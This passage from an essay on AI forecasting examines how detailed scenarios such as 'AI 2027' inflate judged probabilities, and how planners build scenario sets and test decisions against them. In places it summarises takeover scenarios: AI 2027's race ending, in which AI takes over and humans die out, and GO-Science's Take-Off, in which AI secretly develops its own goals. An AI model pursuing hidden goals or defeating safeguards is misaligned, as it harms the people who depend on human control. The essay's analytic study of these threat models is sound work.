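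In an experiment before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Each group became more inclined to expect the result it had imagined. In *The Availability Heuristic*, Kitzmann and Mistele describe a second experiment, in which students at the University of Pittsburgh imagined a good or a bad season for their football team, and the result was similar. The students knew the exercise was hypothetical.

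They had learned nothing new about the election or the team. Since the two election groups moved in opposite directions, one of them must have moved away from the truth. So the feeling that an event has become more likely is poor evidence that it has.

### Support theory

Tversky and Derek Koehler later developed a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. Each description brings some evidence to mind, which the theory calls its support, written *s*. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

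*s*(H) / (*s*(H) + *s*(A)).

A more detailed description usually brings more evidence to mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives "AI causes a disaster by 2035" a support of 1 and "it doesn't" a support of 9. The reader's probability of a disaster is 1/10, or 10%. Someone then splits the disaster into cyberattacks, engineered diseases, loss of control and any other cause. The list reminds the reader of things they had forgotten, and the support for a disaster rises to 3. The probability is now 3/12, or 25%, though the event is the same.

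Splitting up the alternative has the opposite effect. If the reader then lists the ways the world could avoid a disaster, and the support for that side also triples, the probability returns to 3/30, or 10%. A reader who has just finished a detailed story should therefore look for an equally detailed one with a different outcome.

People might raise their estimates because they take a detailed question as a hint that the event is likely. Tversky and Koehler tested this by using the last digit of each person's phone number to choose the question. Someone whose number ended in 3, for example, estimated the percentage of couples with three children. Nobody could have taken the digit as a hint, but the average answers for the different digits added up to more than 100%. Doctors at Stanford also gave inconsistent answers when they judged a hypothetical patient.

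The formula is less reliable than the basic effect. It implies that the judged probabilities of two opposite outcomes always add up to 100%. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums both above and below 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Consultants sell scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence, because imagining other futures should remind people that they might be wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried them on political experts and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The exercises covered the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy.

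Tetlock first asked the experts simply whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. He then divided the possible futures into many branches, which combined election results for the separatist party, the outcome of a referendum in Quebec, economic downturns and how bitter the dispute became. The experts gave each branch a probability, and the average total rose to 1.58, according to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*.

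The effect was largest among the people who normally forecast best, whom Tetlock called foxes because they draw on many ideas and change their minds readily. Their probabilities added up to 2.09. Foxes who specialised in the subject were the most affected, according to the economics site Econlib (2006). Hedgehogs, Tetlock's name for experts who apply one big theory to everything, dismissed the odder possibilities, which protected them in this case.

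Experts can make their probabilities add up to 1 again by dividing each by the total, but this doesn't restore their original opinion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert starts with a 20% chance that Canada breaks up. After the exercise, the paths to a break-up add up to 70% and the paths on which Canada survives add up to 88%. Dividing the 70% by the total of 158% gives a 44% chance of a break-up, more than double the original figure, although the expert has learned no new facts. Tetlock's foxes ended up with different forecasts from their original ones, and their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs.

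LeCompte notes in *Expert Political Judgment* that the evidence on accuracy is limited. Canada stayed together, so an exercise that made a break-up seem more likely was bound to look bad. But Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point in 1995, and the foxes might have looked wise if the vote had gone the other way. Probabilities that total 2.09 are still an error whatever happened to Canada, because they should add up to 1.

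LeCompte also reports that the effect was stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same, and that it grew with the amount of detail. Most AI scenarios are very detailed stories about enormous change, and many of their readers are open-minded people who know the subject well. If Tetlock's results also apply to AI scenarios, these readers should be especially careful.

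### The story told in AI 2027

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field and uses each of its AI systems to help build the next:

| Date in the story | Events |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Companies sell AI agents that are impressive but unreliable |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1, which is very good at helping with AI research |
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI |
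| Mid-2026 | China starts merging its AI companies' research and building a huge data centre at a nuclear power plant |
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs, and 10,000 people protest in Washington |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 can triple the pace of algorithmic progress |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human thinking speed |
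| 2028 | Agent-5 far surpasses the best people in every field |

In the darker of the two endings, called "race", AI takes over and people die out. By 2035, bioengineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves" sit in office-like rooms, viewing reports on the AI's work and approving of everything.

The team has said that it wasn't trying to reach any particular ending. Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging, and Kokotajlo and colleagues joke that "the fun parts of the story are his". They had good reason to want a readable story, but part of its effect on readers comes from Alexander's skill as a writer and not from the forecasting.

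The amount of detail also doesn't show how confident the authors were. A note in the story, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that events up to the end of 2026 rest mainly on extrapolated trends and that later events are much less certain. The authors thought AI's progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times faster or slower. The story still describes 2027 month by month, so readers who skip the note could easily take the theft of Agent-2 to be as well supported as the prediction of unreliable agents in 2025.

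*AI 2027* reached a very large audience for a forecast. Marcus reports in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that Vice President JD Vance has said he read it. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio recommended it for noticing important questions, but added that nobody has a crystal ball. Manuel suggested sharing it with sceptics and with people new to the risks of AGI. It is most likely to change these readers' opinions, because they have thought least about other ways the future could go.

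The older experiments can't show how much *AI 2027* persuaded its readers. In most of them, people read a sentence or two, or imagined a scenario for a few minutes. A long story might have a stronger effect, but it also gives readers more arguments to assess and more chances to disagree.

### Marcus's eight lottery tickets

The AI critic Marcus argued in 2025 that *AI 2027* persuades mainly through storytelling. He compared it to the Linda problem and called it "a house of improbable longshots". To illustrate, he supposed that the story needed eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance. The chance of all eight is then 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion.

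This calculation gives far too low a probability, because the developments are not independent. AI that is excellent at AI research would make several of the later advances more likely, which is the main idea of the story. Suppose the first step has a 5% chance, and each of the other seven has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of all eight is then 0.05 × 0.5⁷, or about one in 2,600, which is still small but ten million times larger than Marcus's figure. Almost any future, including the one that happens, will look impossible if someone splits it into enough steps and gives each a low probability.

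His argument about timing was stronger. An outcome that needs several things to be in place can't happen until the slowest of them arrives. If it needs two independent advances, and each has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, the chance of having both by then is only 25%. A scenario that gives each advance its median date and puts the outcome soon afterwards therefore has the outcome happening too early, even if the date for each advance is reasonable.

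Marcus also noticed that the story tends to turn to politics where the technology needs explaining. Readers learn that the President has seen an early version of Agent-3 in a briefing, but little about how OpenBrain built it. It is useful to check any scenario for such gaps, because an author who skips an important step may have no account of how it would happen.

His doubts about the technology have proved less accurate. He expected systems like Agent-1 to remain little more than buggy demonstrations for years, but by late 2026 even the critics of METR's Anthropic study accepted that AI was doing useful research work. Counting the steps in a story shows only that the whole story is less likely than its least likely step. Estimating how much less likely still requires judging each step.

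Marcus also worried about the effects of such stories. He thought *AI 2027* would help AI companies raise money by making AGI seem imminent, and would encourage hawks in Washington and Beijing to race. He offered no measurements of either effect, but an organisation that publishes a frightening scenario should consider who else might find it useful.

### The case for detail

Kokotajlo and colleagues answer that claims about the future are usually too vague to be worth much. They say "painting the whole picture" made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed how likely they thought something was.

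Writing a story can expose contradictions between forecasts. Someone might expect AI to do most office work by 2029 and also expect ordinary tax revenues in 2030. If the two forecasts appear in different reports, the conflict can go unnoticed for years, but an author who has to describe a finance minister preparing the 2030 budget will notice it quickly.

Detail also makes a forecast easier to check. People can look up whether 10,000 protesters came to Washington, but "AI will transform society" is so vague that it can hardly turn out wrong. Tversky and Kahneman noted that an inflation forecast of 6% to 9% is less likely to be right than one of 3% to 12%, but may be more valuable because it is more informative. They also thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set limits on its probability. For instance, a reader who gives a whole story a 2%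 chance must give its outcome at least 2%.

*AI 2027* was also meant to provoke other people into making their own forecasts, with thousands of dollars in prizes planned for the best alternative scenarios. At least one critic, Lunt, did so. He thought *AI 2027* was "way off" and published competing predictions in *My AI Predictions for 2027* so that others could hold him to them.

This is a good reason to write detailed scenarios, but a weaker reason to believe them. The authors learned from the draft they threw away and from all the versions that didn't work, while readers see only the version that did. Being able to check a forecast in 2028 helps someone who has to make a decision before then only by giving the forecaster a reason to be careful.

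### Other paths to the same outcome

Defenders of *AI 2027* can also reply that its exact story doesn't have to come true for its warning to be right. China might never steal a model, and the most advanced AI might belong to two companies instead of one, but people could still lose control of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the story has a 0.1% chance. If 100 other stories, each equally likely, also end in loss of control, and no two of the 101 can happen together, that outcome has a 10.1% chance. So an implausible detail is a reason to doubt the story, but not necessarily its outcome.

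The reply is correct but easy to abuse. Tetlock's experts were adding up the probabilities of different paths when their totals passed 200%. It is safer to estimate the probability of the outcome as a whole and then divide it among the paths. Many paths also lead to good outcomes, including some that nobody has written down.

Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that people tend to overrate careful plans for the same reason. A plan succeeds in one way that is easy to describe, but it can fail in many ways that each seem unlikely. If a plan for controlling AI depends on ten safeguards all working, and each is 90% likely to work given that the others have, the chance that at least one fails is about 65%. So a reassuring story about how a company keeps its AI under control warrants as much suspicion as a frightening one.

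### Futures that nobody has pictured

People may also give too little probability to events they have never pictured. Kitzmann and Mistele quote Robert Kates's 1962 study of how managers prepared for floods, which found that recent floods seemed to set "an upper bound to the size of loss" that managers worried about. They could not easily imagine a flood unlike any they had seen, so they didn't prepare for one.

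AI forecasters have made errors that look similar. The AI researchers whose forecast for the solution of a famous mathematics problem was 28 years too late may have had trouble picturing how a machine would do it. A vivid scenario could make such people's estimates more accurate. The same may have been true of the forecasters in Istanbul who weren't reminded of Poland.

But a story can make an outcome seem more likely to readers whether or not they had underestimated it. The size of this effect depends partly on the quality of the writing, which has nothing to do with the evidence. People who have never considered a possibility have a good reason to read a scenario about it, but they should still estimate its probability separately.

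### Separating the claims from the story

A planner can do this in an afternoon:

1. Before reading the scenario, write down the chance of the outcome that matters for the decision.
2. After reading it, list the main events and cross out every one that the outcome could happen without.
3. Estimate each remaining claim on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, then multiply.
4. Write, or ask a colleague to write, an equally detailed story in which the outcome doesn't happen.
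5. Estimate the outcome again and compare the answer with the first one.

For a government worried about losing control of AI by 2035, most of *AI 2027* disappears at the second step. The outcome doesn't require OpenBrain, the theft of Agent-2, the protest or the corgi-like creatures. About four claims remain, shown here with invented probabilities:

| Claim | Chance, if the claims above it are true |
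|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all AI research by 2030 | 70% |
| It then produces AI far more capable than people in most fields | 40% |
| That AI has harmful goals, which its developers fail to correct | 30% |
| It defeats the remaining safeguards by 2035 | 50% |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 4%. Raising any one of them to certainty would give 14% at most, so someone who finished reading the race ending thinking the chance was 30% must disagree with at least two of these numbers or know of another route to the outcome. There may well be other routes. For example, many copies of an AI that is only as capable as people might be enough, and the estimate should include some probability for that.

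The estimates can also be too low, because people may repeat Marcus's mistake of judging each claim without assuming the earlier ones. It helps to ask about frequencies, as in the heart-attack experiment: "Imagine 100 futures in which AI does nearly all AI research by 2030. In how many does it go on to far surpass people?"

The opposite story has to be as vivid as the original and contradict it on the claims that matter. The more hopeful ending of *AI 2027* shares the first two claims, so it can't serve as the opposite story for them. A better one would have a company automate its research in 2028 and then run short of chips for experiments. Its AI could spend 2030 waiting for the results of medical trials, while engineers find and fix its worst behavior in testing. The story should also have dates, a worried president and one or two memorable scenes.

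An organisation can measure how much a scenario's detail sways its own staff by copying the Istanbul experiment. It gives a randomly chosen half of them the full scenario and the other half the bare claims, then asks everyone how likely the outcome is. If those who read the full scenario give much higher estimates, the organisation can ask which of the scenario's arguments account for the difference.

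Individual readers should ask themselves the same question at the last step. If the new estimate differs from the one they wrote down at the start, they should be able to name the fact or argument that changed their mind. If all they can name is a memorable scene, they should go back to their first estimate.

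## Building a set of scenarios for AI progress

Even when reduced to its main claims, a story gives a planner only one future to prepare for, while a scenario set gives several. Most of the work of building a set comes before writing any stories.

### From a decision to a set of stories

Suppose an education ministry must decide by March 2027 how many places to fund on a three-year accountancy course. The first students would start in 2028 and graduate in 2031. The ministry could build a set in eight steps:

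1. State the decision and the dates that matter. Here these are the number of places and the years from 2031 to about 2036, when the graduates will be starting their careers.
2. List the forces that could affect the decision, such as AI's skill at accounting, its price, the rules on who may sign off a company's accounts, and the number of 18-year-olds.
3. Separate what is nearly certain from what is uncertain. Everyone who will be 18 in 2028 is already alive, so the ministry can look that number up.
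4. Keep only the uncertainties that would change the decision. Rivalry between the United States and China may shape the century, but it doesn't belong in this set if the ministry would fund the same number of places either way.
5. Combine the possible outcomes of the remaining uncertainties.
6. Remove combinations that contradict themselves, such as AI doing nearly all of junior accountants' work while firms hire more juniors than ever to do it.
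7. Write each remaining combination as a story with dates and causes, so that readers can see how the world gets there.
8. Ask outsiders to attack the stories, then rewrite them.

At the third step, planners can treat some physical limits as fixed. *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a set of three scenarios from the German appliedAI Institute, assumes that a new data centre takes two to four years to go from decision to operation.

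The fourth step is easy to get wrong. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios that the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote for the whole British government. The health department adapted them to focus on how hospitals would use and govern advanced AI, rather than whether such AI would exist. The department therefore assumed high capability and kept only three scenarios. That assumption looks reasonable after 2026, but organisations also adopt AI quickly in all three. The set therefore leaves out a possibility that GO-Science acknowledges, which is that hospitals could have very capable AI that patients or regulators refuse to accept.

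Outside criticism can change the structure of a set of scenarios as well as its details. In response to reviewers' comments, GO-Science separated how widely people use AI from how many jobs it replaces. It could then include two scenarios with equally capable and heavily used AI, one with stable employment and the other with recession-level unemployment.

### Two-by-two grids

The simplest way to combine uncertainties is to choose two, give each two outcomes and fill in the four boxes. The ministry's grid might look like this:

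| | The law requires a qualified human to check accounts | AI may sign off accounts |
|---|---|---|
| **AI still needs close supervision** | The profession changes slowly | Few firms use their new freedom |
| **AI does most accounting work unaided** | A small number of highly paid checkers | Almost no jobs for new graduates |

People can remember four boxes and argue about them in a meeting, but a grid produces four scenarios whether or not the decision needs four. The ministry would fund about the same number of places in both top-row scenarios, so it could merge them. Pierre Wack built his first, unsuccessful set of scenarios at Shell by combining two uncertainties in this way.

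Two uncertainties are also rarely enough for AI. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, introduces the five scenarios in *The future of AI* with two variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one developer or several control the most advanced AI. These variables give only four combinations, so at least two of the scenarios must differ in some other way. In "Diplomacy" and "Arms Race", for example, AI research advances at the same pace until 2027, and the main difference is how governments respond.

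### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis can handle more uncertainties. Scenario writers list the possible outcomes of each uncertainty, write out every combination and remove those that make no sense.

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the British government's earlier set, used five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, giving 32 combinations. The team checked each outcome against every other, which left 13 combinations. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

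The think tank CFG explains in an account of its method that its team started with 25 factors. The team dropped those that mattered mainly through their effect on others, such as a global recession, and those that were mostly consequences, such as job losses. It turned the remaining nine into yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI could make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster.

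Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers, too many to consider one by one. But they form only 36 pairs, and ruling out one combination of answers to a pair removes a quarter of the futures. The four rules that CFG describes would reduce the total like this:

| Rule | Futures left |
|---|---|
| None | 512 |
| No US–China arms race unless AI can automate AI research | 384 |
| No developer a year ahead of all others while the US leads China by less than a year, unless there is an international agreement | 336 |
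| Ignore whether AI shares its developers' goals if it can't automate AI research | 280 |
| No powerful open models without large-scale misuse | 210 |

CFG left out futures in which powerful open models, which anyone can download and run, cause no large-scale harm, because misuse mattered more for policy. It said explicitly that it did not omit these futures because it thought them unlikely. The stories are therefore not evidence that open models usually lead to disaster.

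The team reduced the rest to about ten by grouping similar futures and choosing those it thought policymakers most needed to see, so much of the selection still depended on judgement. Unlike a grid, this method lets outsiders see which futures the team removed and why, and argue for putting one back.

The team then showed drafts to about 20 experts. It had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but some experts thought the rivals might settle into a long, tense stand-off. CFG included both endings. Each of its five scenarios now has two endings, making ten in all.

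### Bands of progress speed

A set of scenarios can also divide the future by how fast AI improves. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, uses four classes, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each has a historical parallel. Passenger aircraft got faster until about 1960, then levelled off at around 500 knots. The discovery of new antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, computer chips doubled in power about every two years for five decades, and the cost of reading DNA fell faster and faster.

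The paper scores AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all of them. Those scores stay the same until 2030 if progress stalls. If it accelerates, AI reaches 5 on the seven abilities that don't involve physical action and 4 on the two that do.

Bands are easy to compare with measurements, but they don't show uneven progress. Hobbs and colleagues therefore added eight variants, including "Forgetful AI", in which reasoning improves quickly while memory and learning lag. Bands also leave out who controls AI and what happens to jobs.

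GO-Science combines the two approaches. It has three bands of capability, with two contrasting stories in each of the lower two and one in the highest. It scores every story from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties:

| Scenario | Capability | Spread of access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
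| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A table like this also shows which combinations are missing. Take-Off is the only scenario with the fastest progress, and in it AI has secretly developed goals of its own. If a policy fails in that scenario, a planner can't tell whether the speed or the hidden goals caused the failure. A sixth scenario with equally fast progress but secure AI would separate the two.

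The four sets make different choices:

| Set | Scenarios | What separates them | Probabilities | Government action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues, for the OECD | 4 | Speed of progress to 2030 | None | One possible cause of faster or slower progress |
| GO-Science, June 2026 | 5 | Three speeds and five other uncertainties | None | Leaves out UK policy |
| CFG | 5, with two endings each | Speed and control, drawn from nine questions | None | Includes international agreements |
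| appliedAI Institute | 3 | Speed of progress over 36 months | 5%, 50% and 45% | Leaves out regulation |

### Whether to attach probabilities

Of the four sets, only the German one gives probabilities. In August 2026 the appliedAI Institute gave a 5% chance to "Plateau", 50% to "Continued Pace" and 45% to "Accelerated Pace". It uses these figures to sort 33 proposed measures for Europe. Twenty are worth taking in all three scenarios, eight in the two faster ones (95% combined), and five only in "Accelerated Pace".

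The other scenario sets leave out probabilities for several reasons. GO-Science argues that when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, calculating probabilities can't remove the uncertainty. The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted had little confidence in their own predictions for 2030. CFG considered adding likelihoods but wanted readers to examine each path without being told which was more probable. A reader who sees "5%" beside a scenario may well skip it, even if it would ruin their plan.

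The probabilities of a set of scenarios add up to 100% only if exactly one of the scenarios will happen. The appliedAI Institute defined its three speeds to meet this condition, but the five British scenarios don't meet it, since GO-Science expects the real future to include elements of them all. A detailed scenario is also very unlikely to come true exactly as written, so a figure like 20% can only refer to a broader class of futures that resemble it.

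But readers can still supply their own probabilities when the scenarios leave them out. Someone who treats the five British scenarios as equally likely gives a 40% chance to slow progress, because two of the five are slow, and a 20% chance to Take-Off. Those figures result from the number of scenarios in each band, and nobody at GO-Science chose them as probabilities.

Planners often need only a rough probability. Suppose a precaution costs £2 million and would save £20 million if AI progress accelerated. It is worth taking if the chance of acceleration is above 10%, so a 45% chance leads to the same decision as a 50% chance, but a 5% chance leads to a different one. A set of scenarios without probabilities doesn't help planners judge whether the chance is above 10%.

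The best compromise is to give probabilities for the speed bands but not for the stories. Scenario writers could collect estimates from several forecasters who disagree, and show them only after readers have worked through every scenario. They also need to explain how to tell afterwards which band occurred. The appliedAI Institute does this partly with test scores. On the coding test SWE-bench, a score approaching 90% indicates continued pace and one above 95% indicates acceleration. These thresholds are clear, but a few points on one test are a weak basis for choosing between bands.

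### The pull of the middle

When a set has slow, medium and fast scenarios, readers tend to treat the medium one as the forecast and the others as its margin of error. They then plan for only one future, which scenarios are meant to prevent. A label like "Continued Pace" encourages this because it sounds like the neutral assumption.

An even number of scenarios removes the exact middle, but readers may still choose the ones near it. Most of what the OECD's experts expected for 2030 fell in the two middle classes, although they all thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. The British set handles this better because its two middle scenarios have the same capability score but very different effects on jobs, so a reader who chooses the middle speed still has to plan for both.

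Which scenario looks like the middle one also depends on how extreme the authors make the slowest and fastest ones. If they add an even faster scenario, the old fast one starts to look moderate, though nothing about AI has changed.

### Shared authors and missing governments

These sets agree with one another more than independent work would, because they share contributors and source material. Hamish Hobbs drafted the OECD paper, advised GO-Science on the British set and contributed to the scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). Dexter Docherty, his co-author on the OECD paper, also contributed to the CFG scenarios. Three forecasters from earlier sections, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Tom Davidson, gave CFG feedback, and CFG used *AI 2027*'s projections of computing power as an upper limit for most of its own.

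Reports can also influence each other. The writers of the *International AI Safety Report* commented on the OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. According to the OECD's page on the paper, it then contributed to the 2026 edition of the safety report. GO-Science cites both the paper and the report.

This is normal in a small field, and nobody has hidden it. But it makes the similar ranges in the four sets much weaker evidence than if four teams had reached them separately. Three of the sets also use METR's time horizons. If these exaggerate what AI can do in real workplaces, all three sets will be wrong in the same direction. A team building a new set should include at least one person who rejects the set's main measure of progress.

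The British scenarios leave out UK policy so that officials can see what a new policy would change. This makes the futures look worse than they probably would be. In the earlier set, GO-Science called it "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030. That set also deliberately included no mostly favourable scenario, and GO-Science added Augmented Growth in 2026 partly to provide more balance.

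A company or hospital has less reason to leave out government action, because it can't control the law and needs to prepare for changes in it. The appliedAI Institute excludes regulation because it thinks regulation affects how people use AI, not how fast the technology improves. That is doubtful, since a government could directly limit the training of large models. Hobbs and colleagues list policy among the possible causes of a stall, and one of the think tank's nine questions is whether at least 20 countries or regions will agree to restrict powerful models. A sensible rule is to include everyone's choices except the planner's own.

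### Checking the slow scenarios against 2026

The slow end of a set goes out of date first. For software tasks, Hobbs and colleagues started from a 50% time horizon of 137 minutes, which matches METR's figure for GPT-5, released in August 2025. They then applied a different growth rule for each class. Applying the same rules from August 2025 to November 2026 gives the last column:

| Class | Growth rule | OECD figure for mid-2030 | Same rule, November 2026 |
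|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Slows | First doubling takes 7 months, each later one 30% longer | 2 days | 8 hours |
| Continues | Doubles every 7 months | 24 days | 10 hours |
| Accelerates | First doubling takes 7 months, each later one 10% shorter | Over a month | 11 hours |

A day in the paper means 24 hours, so "2 days" is at least 48 hours of work and "24 days" is about 14 working weeks. METR's November result of about one working week, or 40 hours, is well above all four lines and close to the slowing class's prediction for 2030.

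Progress had overtaken the stalling figure before the paper came out in February 2026. Evidence collection for the paper ended in October 2025, and a model released the next month had a horizon of more than five hours.

But AI didn't necessarily accelerate in 2026. Doubling every 3.6 months from the same starting point gives 41 hours, almost exactly the November result, and METR's data had already suggested a similar pace since 2024. The OECD paper used the slower average since 2019, so events that count as steady progress against the recent trend count as more than acceleration against the paper's. Authors who name a band "Progress Continues" should say which trend they expect to continue.

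METR changed its test during this period, so the comparison is rough, but the change is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap. A more serious doubt is how well the results carry over to ordinary work. OpenAI's agents still failed about half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, which is close to the OECD's stalling figure. The stalling class may also still describe robots fairly well.

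Two other slow scenarios have had mixed results:

| Scenario | What it describes | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "AI Disappoints", from the earlier GO-Science set | AI improves more slowly than many expected, investors are disappointed and uptake is mixed | AI improved faster than most forecasters had expected; OpenAI and Anthropic reached combined sales of about $100 billion a year |
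| "Plateau", from CFG | Progress flattens further by late 2026 and funding for huge data centres dries up, but coding agents become routine | Time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months; the four largest US cloud companies were investing over $600 billion in the year; coding agents were widespread |

"AI Disappoints" has so far been wrong about the technology, but two of its other elements could still come true. Uptake remains uneven, and if competition keeps prices low, investors could lose a lot of money even on AI that works well. In June 2026, GO-Science replaced the scenario with "Slow Burn", which includes a market crash in 2028. GO-Science now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, because companies would keep finding new uses for existing systems even if those systems stopped improving much.

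Both scenarios score 1 for capability, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the scale has changed. In the new set, even a 1 means AI substantially more capable than mid-2026 systems. Slow Burn's AI writes nearly all code and can do technical tasks that would take an experienced person days.

The new British set also has a gap, because progress slows only after 2028 in both of its slow scenarios. Planners can't use either to test a plan against a slowdown in 2027, which shortages of chips or money could cause and the evidence from 2026 doesn't rule out.

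### Keeping a set up to date

Scenario sets also age before they are published. The first British set drew on work for a summit in November 2023, and the government published it in April 2025. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI's time horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so a set can be badly out of date by the time it appears.

The appliedAI Institute tries to avoid this by publishing a "living outlook", with AI collecting the news and experts reviewing it. Even so, some parts are more out of date than others. In August 2026 the page gave two figures for the largest cloud companies' spending that year, over $600 billion and more than $350 billion. It also included a forecast that AI would manage two-week tasks by 2029. If that means two working weeks, AI would reach that point in early 2027 at the pace METR reported in November.

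One sign of the institute's Plateau scenario is that scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, stay below 50%. The page already reports a best score of 84.6%, so that threshold is out of date. The scenario can still happen, because the institute defines it as little improvement on today's models.

A set of scenarios will last longer if its writers put numbers like these in a dated table, updated every few months, instead of in the stories. Stories about who controls AI or what the law allows change more slowly. The slow scenario needs rewriting most often, and it should always start from the present. For a planner at the end of 2026, it might begin in January 2027, when AI can already do a week's programming but the next, much larger models prove hardly any better.

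## Testing plans against scenarios

A planner tests a plan by working out how well it would do in each scenario and comparing it with the alternatives. People who disagree sharply about AI timelines often find that they should do the same thing.

### A water company's choice

Suppose a water company runs its pumps on old control software and worries that AI will make such systems cheap to break into. "Fast progress" means that this happens by the end of 2028, and "slow progress" means that it doesn't. The company has three options, with invented costs:

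- **Prepare.** Replace the software now for £10 million.
- **Wait.** Spend nothing. If progress is slow, this costs nothing, but if it is fast, attacks cost £100 million.
- **Stage.** Spend £3 million now on a design and supplier contracts. If progress is fast, a rushed replacement costs another £25 million.

If *p* is the chance of fast progress, the expected cost is 10 for preparing, 100*p* for waiting, and 3 + 25*p* for staging. Staging has the lowest expected cost when *p* is between 4% and 28%, waiting when *p* is lower, and preparing when *p* is higher.

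| Chance of fast progress | Wait | Stage | Prepare | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £2.0m | £3.5m | £10m | Wait |
| 10% | £10.0m | £5.5m | £10m | Stage |
| 35% | £35.0m | £11.8m | £10m | Prepare |
| 80% | £80.0m | £23.0m | £10m | Prepare |

Two directors who put the chance at 35% and 80% should both vote to prepare, even though their estimates are far apart. Two others who put it at 2% and 10% are much closer but should vote differently, because preparing is justified at 10% and not at 2%.

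The thresholds depend on the costs, and the company may be as unsure of those as it is of the future of AI. If attacks would cost £40 million instead of £100 million, waiting is cheapest when the chance of fast progress is up to 20%, and staging is cheapest only between 20% and 28%. A director who gives fast progress a 10% chance should therefore find out more about how much damage an attack would do before reading another AI forecast.

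The same figures show how much a better forecast is worth. At 20%, the best option is staging, at an average cost of £8 million. If the company knew the future, it would prepare only when progress was going to be fast, at an average cost of £2 million, so a perfect forecast would be worth £6 million. For a director who starts at 80%, it would be worth only £2 million, because that director would prepare in most cases anyway.

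### Choosing without probabilities

If the directors can't agree on any probability, they can compare regrets. The regret of an option is how much more it costs than the best option in the same scenario.

| Option | Regret if progress is slow | Regret if progress is fast | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | £0 | £90m | £90m |
| Stage | £3m | £18m | £18m |
| Prepare | £10m | £0 | £10m |

A company that wants to minimize its worst-case regret should prepare. Choosing this way is useful when nobody has any idea of the odds, but the choice is the same whether fast progress has a 50% chance or a one-in-a-million chance. If the chance is 5%, preparing costs more than twice as much on average as staging.

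Another odd feature of the rule is that adding an option the company would reject can change which of the other options it should choose. Suppose the company could also sell its manual back-up controls, which would earn it £10 million if progress is slow and cost it £200 million if progress is fast. The worst regret of selling is £190 million, so the company wouldn't do it. But the best possible result under slow progress is now a gain of £10 million, which raises the worst regret of preparing from £10 million to £20 million. The worst regret of staging is still £18 million, so the company should now switch from preparing to staging.

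### Robust decision making

Two scenarios may not include the conditions that would make a plan fail. Staging works only if the company has time to replace the software once it sees that progress is fast. If a rushed replacement takes a year and attacks begin after six months, the company pays for the first stage and then suffers the full damage, for a total of £103 million.

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a method for finding such conditions, called robust decision making. Analysts start with a plan and look for futures in which it would fail, whereas planners usually predict the future first and then look for the best plan for it. A computer calculates how the plan would do in hundreds or thousands of futures, and the analysts look for what the failures have in common. They then change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again. They wait until the end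 to ask how likely the conditions are, when they know which probabilities matter.

RAND researchers tried this with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which manages water in part of Southern California. The agency's long-term plan did worst when the climate became much drier, less rain soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced the water it could import. The agency could then ask how likely that combination was, a much narrower question than how the climate will change.

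The water company's choice depends largely on how much warning it would get. Suppose fast progress has a 20% chance, and *q* is the chance that the warning comes too late if progress is fast. Staging then has an expected cost of 3 + 0.2 × (25 + 75*q*), which is less than 10 only if *q* is below about 13%. Staging therefore makes sense only if the company is at least 87% sure that it would get enough warning of fast progress, which depends partly on choosing good warning signs. The company could make the plan safer by starting with the parts of the system that take longest to replace.

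The method needs a model that can calculate how each plan would do in each future. Water engineers have had such models for decades, but models of how AI will affect society are new and disputed. Running a poor model ten thousand times doesn't improve it, because every run repeats the same mistakes. A plan that does acceptably in every future can also be a bad choice if it does much worse than the alternatives in the most likely future.

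### RAND's advice on AI

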